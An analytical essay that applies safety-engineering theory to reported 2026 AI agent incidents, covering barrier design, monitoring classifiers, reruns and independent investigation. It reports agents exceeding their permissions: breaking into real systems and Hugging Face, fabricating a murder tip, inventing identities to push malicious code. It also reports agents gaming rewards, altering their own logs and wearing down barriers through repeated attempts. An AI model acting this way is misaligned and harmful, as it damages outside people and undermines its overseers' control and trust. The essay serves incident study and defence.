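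As Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of cases, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The "4" in Rijo's headline is the number of categories. The only measure of how often Claude worked around a restriction is therefore the word "most", which describes the cases Anthropic found, not Claude's behaviour in general.

Figures from other sources vary widely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a UK AI Security Institute evaluation. This is probably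 the evaluation in which an agent invented several identities to get malicious code into an open-source project.

The two rates measure different things. An agent may need hundreds of completions for one long task. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a workaround, a task of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance. The conditions differed even more. The Institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and without the usual cyber safeguards. A company can't safely use either rate to estimate how often its own agent will work around a barrier.

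Anthropic judged that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier security incidents. That seems a fair description of the harm done, but it is a poor measure of the danger. An analyst using STPA would ask what each action could have led to under worst-case conditions, and those conditions were mostly outside Anthropic's control.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It says the tools blocked every case in the report, but it already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would catch new workarounds. Cutting off the internet is a stronger measure because it works even when the monitors fail to detect the behaviour. However, it also prevents evaluations that need the internet to grade Claude on real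 tasks, and it does not protect customers whose agents are still online.

### A false tip in a murder case

The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July, in an automated test, it was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented witness statement.

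The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the website's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to the police.

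The notification came 81 days after the tip. The police described a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip and called it unacceptable. Some of the delay probably arose because Anthropic searched for severe incidents before mild ones. That order was sensible for finding the worst cases quickly, but it protected the police poorly, since they could have spent those weeks following a false lead. It isn't clear when Anthropic found the tip, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow notification.

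Although Anthropic describes most of its cases as "persistence", the tip doesn't fit that description well. The form exists so that the public can send tips, so it had no obvious restriction to work around. The problem was that a model in a test had instructions to make up tasks on randomly chosen pages and was able to submit whatever it wrote. An investigator using CAST would ask who was responsible for keeping test actions away from real services. As far as the public record shows, Claude's judgement was the only safeguard. The test should have used copies of the websites or blocked form submissions.

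Claude still showed poor judgement in inventing evidence about a murder. A temp asked to practise on random web pages would probably know not to do this without being told.

### Repeated attempts on one barrier

Engineers can estimate how often a relief valve sticks, leaks or opens too late. Unlike a stuck valve, an agent with a goal may well look for another way to reach it when the first is blocked.

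Some older automation was persistent too. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX received a false reading from one sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. The captain's corrections acted as a barrier, but the program kept pushing the nose down again. This happened more than twenty times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The program only repeated the same action, whereas an agent can change its approach after each failure.

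A barrier that stops nearly every attempt still offers poor protection against an agent that can keep trying all night. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. After 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure may be much lower or much higher than 63%. It is lower if the same attempt always has the same result on a given site. Suppose one website in a hundred has a certain flaw. An agent that tries the same thing 100 times on one site still has only a 1% chance of success, because every later attempt has the same result as the first. The chance can also fall between 1% and 63%. If nine barriers in ten stop every attempt and the tenth lets through one attempt in ten, then 99% of first attempts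 will fail, but an agent that makes 100 attempts on one barrier has about a 10% chance of getting past it.

The figure is higher if the agent learns from its failures, since it can often get a hint from an error message about what to try next. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of its value after each failure, the agent has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 18% for independent attempts at 1% each.

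A tester who tried each barrier once would measure 99% in all these cases. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to let an agent keep trying.

What happens after a failed attempt also matters a great deal. In the next table, attempts are independent, each has a one in a hundred chance of success, and the limit is 100 attempts. Only the chance that a failed attempt ends the task varies.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the task | Chance that the agent gets through |
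|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% |
| Certain | 1% |

Making the barrier ten times stronger, so that it stops 999 attempts in 1,000, would reduce the 63% to just under 10%. Ending the task after one in every ten failures would have about the same effect and may be far easier. Many restrictions just return an error message and leave the agent free to try again.

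Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the PocketOS deletion, CTO Advisor proposed a simpler rule that a permissions failure should always end the task.

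Either approach can go wrong in two ways. First, coding agents constantly fail for innocent reasons, such as a mistyped file name, and a harness that stopped at every failure would be useless, so the rule has to single out attempts that ran into a restriction. Second, if a company automatically restarts each task after it ends, the count resets and the agent can keep trying, so attempts have to be counted across the whole task or evaluation rather than within each run.

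### Adaptation in older accident theories

Systems safety can deal with parts that adapt as well as mechanical parts like valves, because the systems it studied always included many people, who adapt.

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) gives the classic description of how work drifts towards accidents. People have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the third boundary, and nobody can see exactly where it is. Other defences hide the effect of a shortcut, so it becomes a habit. Eventually, after many people's shortcuts have built up over years, an ordinary variation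 in someone's work sets off an accident.

Rasmussen's concept of drift describes the people around an agent very well, but it describes the agent less well. The people click "don't ask again", widen a role's permissions or turn off the approval prompts, and nothing bad happens for months. Claude also looks for an easier route when the approved one is blocked, but it can switch to a forbidden route within a single task and may not do so in the next. An audit every few months could catch the staff's drift, but the agent's detour would be over long before the audit.

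Leveson drew on Rasmussen and built adaptation into STAMP. Controls have to keep enforcing the safety constraints as the people, equipment and goals around them change, and an accident can happen because the controls did not change too. In one of the main cases in *Engineering a Safer World*, two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Over three years, crews and controllers had settled into habits that made the work easier, such as leaving helicopters on a radio frequency that the fighters weren't using. STAMP can therefore accommodate a component that changes its behaviour with less alteration than FRAM, which normally treats technology as steady.

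David Woods of Ohio State University studies how people and automation work together. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) uses the phrase "strong and wrong", from his earlier work with Sidney Dekker, for automation that has the power to act but has a false model of its situation. Woods traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine takes actions that would be right if its model matched the world, but the model doesn't match and the machine can't detect the mismatch.

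A false picture of the world explains only part of Claude's behaviour in the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes Claude taking database credentials from a real security vendor, believing that the whole exercise was simulated. That would make Claude strong and wrong in exactly Wiener's sense. However, Anthropic reported in September that when it edited a transcript to make the surroundings look more clearly real, Mythos 5 recognised that it was now more likely to harm someone and attacked anyway. Better information would therefore not have been a complete remedy.

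Woods's aviation evidence comes from Rayo and colleagues (2025), who re-analysed eighteen incidents and accidents. They followed the automation rather than the pilots' decisions, tracing how mismatches arose between what the machines were doing, what the crew were doing and the actual situation. They found that automated systems could counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a worsening problem. One system could hide another's faulty behaviour by compensating for it, until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Safeguards meant to handle failures sometimes failed, and false alerts prompted crews to do the wrong thing.

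Some of these findings apply to agents almost unchanged. Rayo and colleagues found that hidden links between automated systems could make backups fail together, as the backups and the live data did at PocketOS. They also found that crews could lose track of which system had authority over what. One of their broader themes is that people need new kinds of information when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. Anthropic's staff are now in that position, because they monitor a classifier that monitors Claude.

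The study is a limited guide because it covered eighteen events that had already gone wrong or nearly so, which can't show how often automation helps. All six of the main findings that Woods lists concern hindrance or difficulty. The aircraft also had crews on board, and Rayo and colleagues described pilots as central to resolving trouble by reconfiguring the automation. Nobody who could have reconfigured Claude seems to have been watching when it sent its tip to the police.

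### What agents add

Adaptation is an old problem, but copies of a model differ much less from one another than the people in Rasmussen's theory did, so OpenAI's agents were poor checks on one another. When Anthropic recreated the scenarios behind its security incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions was 82%, according to Security Affairs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in about 31 to 33% of cases, which is still far too many. The improvement does show an advantage of copies, because a developer that trains a better model can replace every copy of the old one, while a hospital can't change every nurse's habits overnight.

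An agent can submit a form in the time it takes a person to read the page, so a reviewer who reads the transcript afterwards can only help repair the damage. A barrier meant to prevent an action has to work before the tool runs, and for most actions that barrier has to be another program.

Many barriers on the web depend on professional norms. A fee on a public database keeps out honest users who haven't paid, even where the technical lock behind it is weak. A clerk who ran into the fee would ask for a budget, knowing that no employer wanted the data badly enough to have it taken without payment and that a clerk who took it might be punished. Similarly, a tip form works because few people are willing to lie to homicide detectives.

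Claude has learned much about such norms from human writing and sometimes acts on them. Anthropic found that in some cases during the September incidents, the models tried to stop the task. But Claude can't lose a licence or face colleagues' disapproval, and its sense of what is acceptable seems to vary with the situation. A website owner who wants to enforce the fee against agents therefore needs a stronger technical barrier. Anthropic's tests and other companies' agents impose this burden on people who never agreed to take part.

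Training may make these problems worse. Developers train agents partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. If 50 of 1,000 training tasks can be completed only by getting around a restriction, and only the result is scored, an agent that always stops at a restriction can score at most 950, while one that never stops can score 1,000. Over many rounds, training would favour the agent that never stops. A factory creates the same problem when it pays bonuses for output and gives no credit for stopping the line, though its workers also bring habits and scruples from elsewhere.

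That is a plausible but unproven cause of Claude's persistence. A workaround that succeeded in a training environment might have earned a reward, so it makes sense that Anthropic included those environments in its review. Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. An obvious change to try would be giving full marks to an agent that correctly reports that it can't finish a task within the rules.

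### Accidents and adversaries

Safety engineers mostly plan for harm that nobody intends, while security engineers plan for an opponent. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, 1995) compares ordinary engineering to programming Murphy's computer, where anything that can go wrong will do so at random, and security engineering to programming Satan's computer, which gives a subtly wrong answer at the worst possible moment.

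An engineer who expects random failures can measure how often each barrier fails and, with care about shared causes, combine the rates, but one who expects an opponent assumes the opponent will find the weakest barrier, so the average strength of the others hardly matters. William Young and Leveson argued in 2014 that safety and security should share a method, because the goal of both is to prevent losses and an unsafe command has to be prevented whether someone gave it by mistake or on purpose. They adapted STPA for security on that basis.

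An agent that means no harm still searches for ways around a barrier much as an opponent would. Claude did not set out to damage a university, but Rijo reports that it exploited a flaw in a university's server. Engineers deciding whether a barrier will hold should therefore assume, as in security, that an opponent will look for a way past it, and have a hired tester or another agent try hard to find one.

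In some respects the agent is harder to stop than a burglar. Security engineers often settle for making an attack take more effort than it is worth, and they count on attackers being afraid of getting caught. Tedious obstacles don't discourage an agent with hours of computing time and one task to finish. OpenAI's agents, many of which had impossible tasks, kept going for days before they broke into Hugging Face.

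The agent's motives, though, are closer to those of an employee who has badly misjudged a situation, so some simple precautions are useful. An agent may press a "request access" button that a burglar would ignore. A company can pay the database fee in advance, name a person for the agent to ask, or tell it plainly that an unfinished task is an acceptable result. It can also stop setting tasks that nobody can complete within the rules. These measures would not hinder a real attacker, and a security engineer might not think of them, but a safety engineer would, because the natural question after an accident is why the worker needed a shortcut.

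The security assumption, which treats the agent as an opponent, is the better one for designing barriers, mainly because being wrong about it does less harm. If the agent turns out to be docile, engineers have wasted money and slowed down some work. But if they assume the agent is a passive component, like a valve, and it searches for a way around the barrier, the barrier fails and someone outside the company may be harmed. Still, a company that treated every agent as an attacker would cut it off from most of what makes it useful. It makes more sense to reserve the strictest treatment for actions that can't be undone or that affect people outside the company.

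Records need the strict treatment as well. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the incidents it reported in September, so the company could learn a lot from the transcripts. But the agent at the AI Security Institute and some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions. Logs should therefore be kept where agents can't write to them, whether or not any of these agents meant harm.

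## Rerunning an incident to separate model from system

After an accident, investigators often want to know whether another operator would have done the same thing. When the operator is a person, they can't test this directly. That person now knows the outcome, and just culture's substitution test only asks colleagues to guess what they would have done. Simulators help a little. After a US Airways jet lost both engines over New York in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, investigators had pilots attempt the emergency in a simulator. Some who turned back immediately reached a runway, but they knew what was coming. When one pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for a surprised crew's reaction time, the simulated aircraft crashed.

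An AI agent can attempt the same task hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts. Investigators can therefore rerun an incident, change one thing at a time, such as the model or a permission, and count how often the agent still does harm. This helps them check how much the accident depended on the model and how much on the system around it.

### OpenAI's hundredfold result

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI found that this rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran in a production harness with the production system prompt (the standing instructions OpenAI gives models in its products) than with the short, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

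Changing the harness while keeping the task the same removed almost all of the attacks. This is strong evidence that the harness contributed to the break-in, and anyone who blames the model alone would have to explain it.

The size of the effect is less certain. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. It doesn't give the number of runs or name the model when presenting the result, and it refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so the result doesn't show which one lowered the rate.

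A ratio also means little without the starting rate. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, a hundredfold drop, about 20 of 20,000 agents would still attack something. In July, a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others.

The result is much weaker evidence about the model. A low rate in the production harness shows that the model mostly behaves when it has that harness's instructions, but it doesn't show what the model would do in a customer's own harness. The test may not have included the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI stopped running that model on 25 July.

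OpenAI's review of its training runs gives a better idea of what that model had learned. In one training task, an agent had to set a post on a local social media site to show a particular time, but the interface had no option for this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time, and it was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. The production harness may therefore suppress a habit that training had strengthened, in which case the model and the harness both belong in the explanation.

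OpenAI also replayed some of the July records through auto-review, a feature in which another model checks risky actions before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. But a replay is a weaker test than a rerun because the recorded agent can't react to being blocked. A live agent might have tried something else, as these agents often did.

### Two models and two harnesses

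OpenAI's result compares harnesses. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, an investigator needs at least two of each. The rates in this table are invented, and show how often an agent attacks something outside its task:

| | Research harness | Production harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 40% | 4% |
| **Model B** | 10% | 1% |

Moving from the research harness to the production harness lowers Model A's rate by 36 percentage points and Model B's by 9, for an average harness effect of 22.5 points. Replacing Model A with Model B lowers the rate by 30 points in the research harness and by 3 in the production harness, for an average model effect of 16.5 points.

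The averages hide an interaction, meaning the benefit of changing the harness depends on the model. The interaction is 27 points (36 − 9, or equivalently 30 − 3). An investigator who tested only Model A would probably call this a harness problem, while one who tested only the research harness would call it a model problem.

An interaction can also appear on one scale and not on another. The production harness divides both models' attack rates by ten, and Model A attacks four times as often as Model B in either harness, so there is no interaction when the rates are compared as ratios. Percentage points are more useful to a company deciding what to fix, because they correspond to numbers of accidents. Replacing Model A with Model B would prevent 300 attacks per 1,000 runs in the research harness but only 30 in the production harness.

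Some real interactions appear on both scales. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, switching from Claude Code to Codex CLI cut Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping by about four-fifths but left GLM-4.6's almost unchanged. In such a case, there is no single answer to what share of an accident was the model's fault.

Anthropic's changing explanation of its own incidents suggests the same difficulty. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a sealed simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. At the time, the company described this as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted by the news site Forkast. A month later Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and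 a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The later explanation fits the reruns better. When Anthropic recreated the scenarios, two newer models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as the earlier ones. The misconfiguration gave Claude real systems to attack, and the choice of model strongly affected whether it did.

### How many runs are enough

Reproducing rare behaviour can take many runs. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since the chance of never seeing it is (1 − 1/1,000)^3,000, or about 5%.

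| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Even after 300 runs with no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 100. Comparing two rare rates takes even more runs. An investigator would need about 23,500 runs of each setup to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

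Common behaviour is easier to measure, but small samples still leave the rate uncertain. The 21% rate of unsanctioned actions that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5 came from 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

Investigators can save effort by restarting an agent partway through a task. Suppose an agent finds a stray password in one run in 100 and then uses it one time in ten, so that both happen in 1 run in 1,000. An agent would probably find the password at least once in about 300 full runs, and would probably use it at least once in about 30 restarts from that point. The restarts should begin from several records, because a single record may be unusual.

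How often a run ends in harm depends heavily on where it starts. According to Forkast, the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July came from six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The recreated scenarios produced severe harm far more often, presumably because they started Claude in a situation that most of the original runs never reached.

The Hugging Face break-in would be harder to rerun because the agents influenced one another, so repeating it with 1,200 agents would give only one independent observation of the group. In a smaller experiment, researchers could run agents individually, with and without a copy of the message board, and count how many joined the attack in each case. They would need a mock version of Hugging Face to avoid risking another break-in.

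A model may also notice that it is in a mock-up, much as the pilots in the simulator knew about the engines. Newer models behaved better in tests after the Mythos 5 incident, but Anthropic and the Institute disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being evaluated, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes. Investigators can vary how realistic the surroundings look and see whether the rate changes, but no mock-up will settle the matter completely.

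### Choosing what to change

An investigator could change almost anything in a rerun, so it helps to start with a list of likely causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort these into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent works. They include its training data, the methods and feedback that shaped it, its system prompt and its harness.
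- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, excessive access to tools or a web page containing hostile instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent does. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound choice incorrectly.

On this account, system and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm. The labels suggest hypotheses, many of which a rerun can test, without implying that an agent thinks like a person. At PocketOS, for example, the overly powerful token was a contextual factor, and the agent's guess that deletion would affect only staging would be an error of understanding. An investigator could rebuild the task with dummy data, then remove the token in one set of runs and tell the agent what the token could reach in another. If telling the agent made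 no difference, the guess was probably not the main cause.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public record doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised that they came from outside and followed them anyway. A developer would need to know which happened, because clearer labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second.

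The framework is weaker on management. It draws partly on Shappell and Wiegmann's aviation classification, which has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences, but its own list of factors has no equivalent levels. It therefore has no obvious place for the June decision to let OpenAI's evaluation continue after an alert. An investigator would also need something like CAST.

Under the framework, developers should keep timestamped records of all inputs and outputs for the model and each part of the harness. They should also keep the exact versions and settings, a log of recent changes, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. Published reports can leave out private data as long as investigators can obtain it. For severe incidents, investigators may need the same model in the same environment, because a rerun with a newer version would test a different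 system.

Companies often delete such records quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip after 81 days. If a customer's incident took that long to emerge, a company with a 30-day limit could already have deleted the evidence.

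### Logs, reasoning and confessions

Activity logs are usually the best evidence of what an agent did, because the harness records each command as it runs. But agents altered some of their own records in the July incident, so investigators should compare logs with a source the agents could not reach, such as the victim's records. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in partly because Hugging Face had independently identified the same stolen credentials.

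Thousands of logs are difficult to analyze reliably. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used for most of the analysis, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another analysis reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. METR checked samples by hand but expects that some errors remain. Having another company's model also read the logs would be a sensible precaution, though it might share some of the same weaknesses.

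A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes as it works, is the next best evidence. The model writes it before acting, so it can't have been invented afterwards to satisfy an investigator, but it can still be incomplete. In a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which Ezell and colleagues cite, models saw worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). They became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but the reasons they gave did not mention the pattern.

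Reruns can test claims about the agents' motives. METR considered the agents' interest in the automated scorer the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face. To test this, an investigator could truthfully tell one group of agents that nobody will check how they obtained their answers. If METR is right, far fewer agents in that group should attack. If they attack as often as agents who weren't told this, OpenAI's emphasis on the search for solutions becomes more convincing.

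An agent's "confession" is much weaker evidence. PocketOS's agent listed the rules it had broken, and Replit's wrote that it had panicked, but each was responding to an angry customer. A model asked to explain itself writes an explanation that fits the session record and the accusation, rather than recalling its motives. After destroying something, people often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could produce the same phrase whatever had led to the command.

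A confession still has some uses. If the agent quotes a rule accurately, the rule was probably in its prompt, so the harness is less likely to have dropped it. OpenAI's experiments with trained confessions also suggest that a model can get better at reporting *whether* it broke a rule. Training a model to report *why* is harder, because nobody has a reliable answer to compare its explanation with.

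An investigator can test whether an agent's confession draws on knowledge beyond the log by giving the same log to an unrelated model and asking it to explain the actions as if they were its own. If the second model's confession is equally convincing, the first adds nothing to the log.

### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, METR called for companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It said independent researchers should lead the investigations or at least review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access those researchers would need. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, on narrower terms than it had called for.

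| What METR proposed | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
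| Retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed questions |

Retraining can test the model's contribution to an incident, just as swapping harnesses can test the system's. OpenAI believes that its agents began using improvised message boards partly because it had trained them to collaborate through an official tool. To test this, researchers could train a copy of the model without the collaboration tasks and see whether it still looked for other agents. This would be expensive for a large model, and a smaller one might behave differently.

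Testing changes together may be the only way to catch interactions between them in training. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. Someone who tested each change separately might have approved them all.

Interviews can explain what a transcript can't, such as why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June and what they thought the message board was. METR's conversations covered the agents' behaviour and the construction of the datasets but not OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigation left out much of what an analyst using CAST would ask first.

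### Access by invitation

METR spent six days at OpenAI and worked from seven agreed questions. It could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. METR says its report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. One of these covers how the main model was trained and used, which a root-cause investigation would particularly need to know.

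The terms can also leave readers with much less evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident investigation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they can't check the main reasons for its conclusions.

METR answers concerns about voluntary access by saying that OpenAI set "an excellent precedent" by inviting outsiders in so early. This argument has some merit. METR began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much broader set. At Anthropic, even preparing for outside review helped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff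 gathering transcripts for METR in August found a set that their own search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

But the precedent includes the restrictions, so another company could offer seven questions and a right of redaction as normal practice. A company with a more embarrassing incident could invite nobody. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage future invitations affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. American air accident investigators face less of that pressure because the law lets them investigate a crash and demand evidence without an airline's permission.

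A legal duty to report serious AI incidents would be more dependable than goodwill, provided that investigators could also get the records and run the model. OpenAI was right to take the main model out of use, but it kept the weights in restricted storage, so outside researchers could still run the model in a sealed copy of the July evaluation, with both the research and production harnesses. That would show whether the hundredfold reduction applies to the model that did most of the damage.
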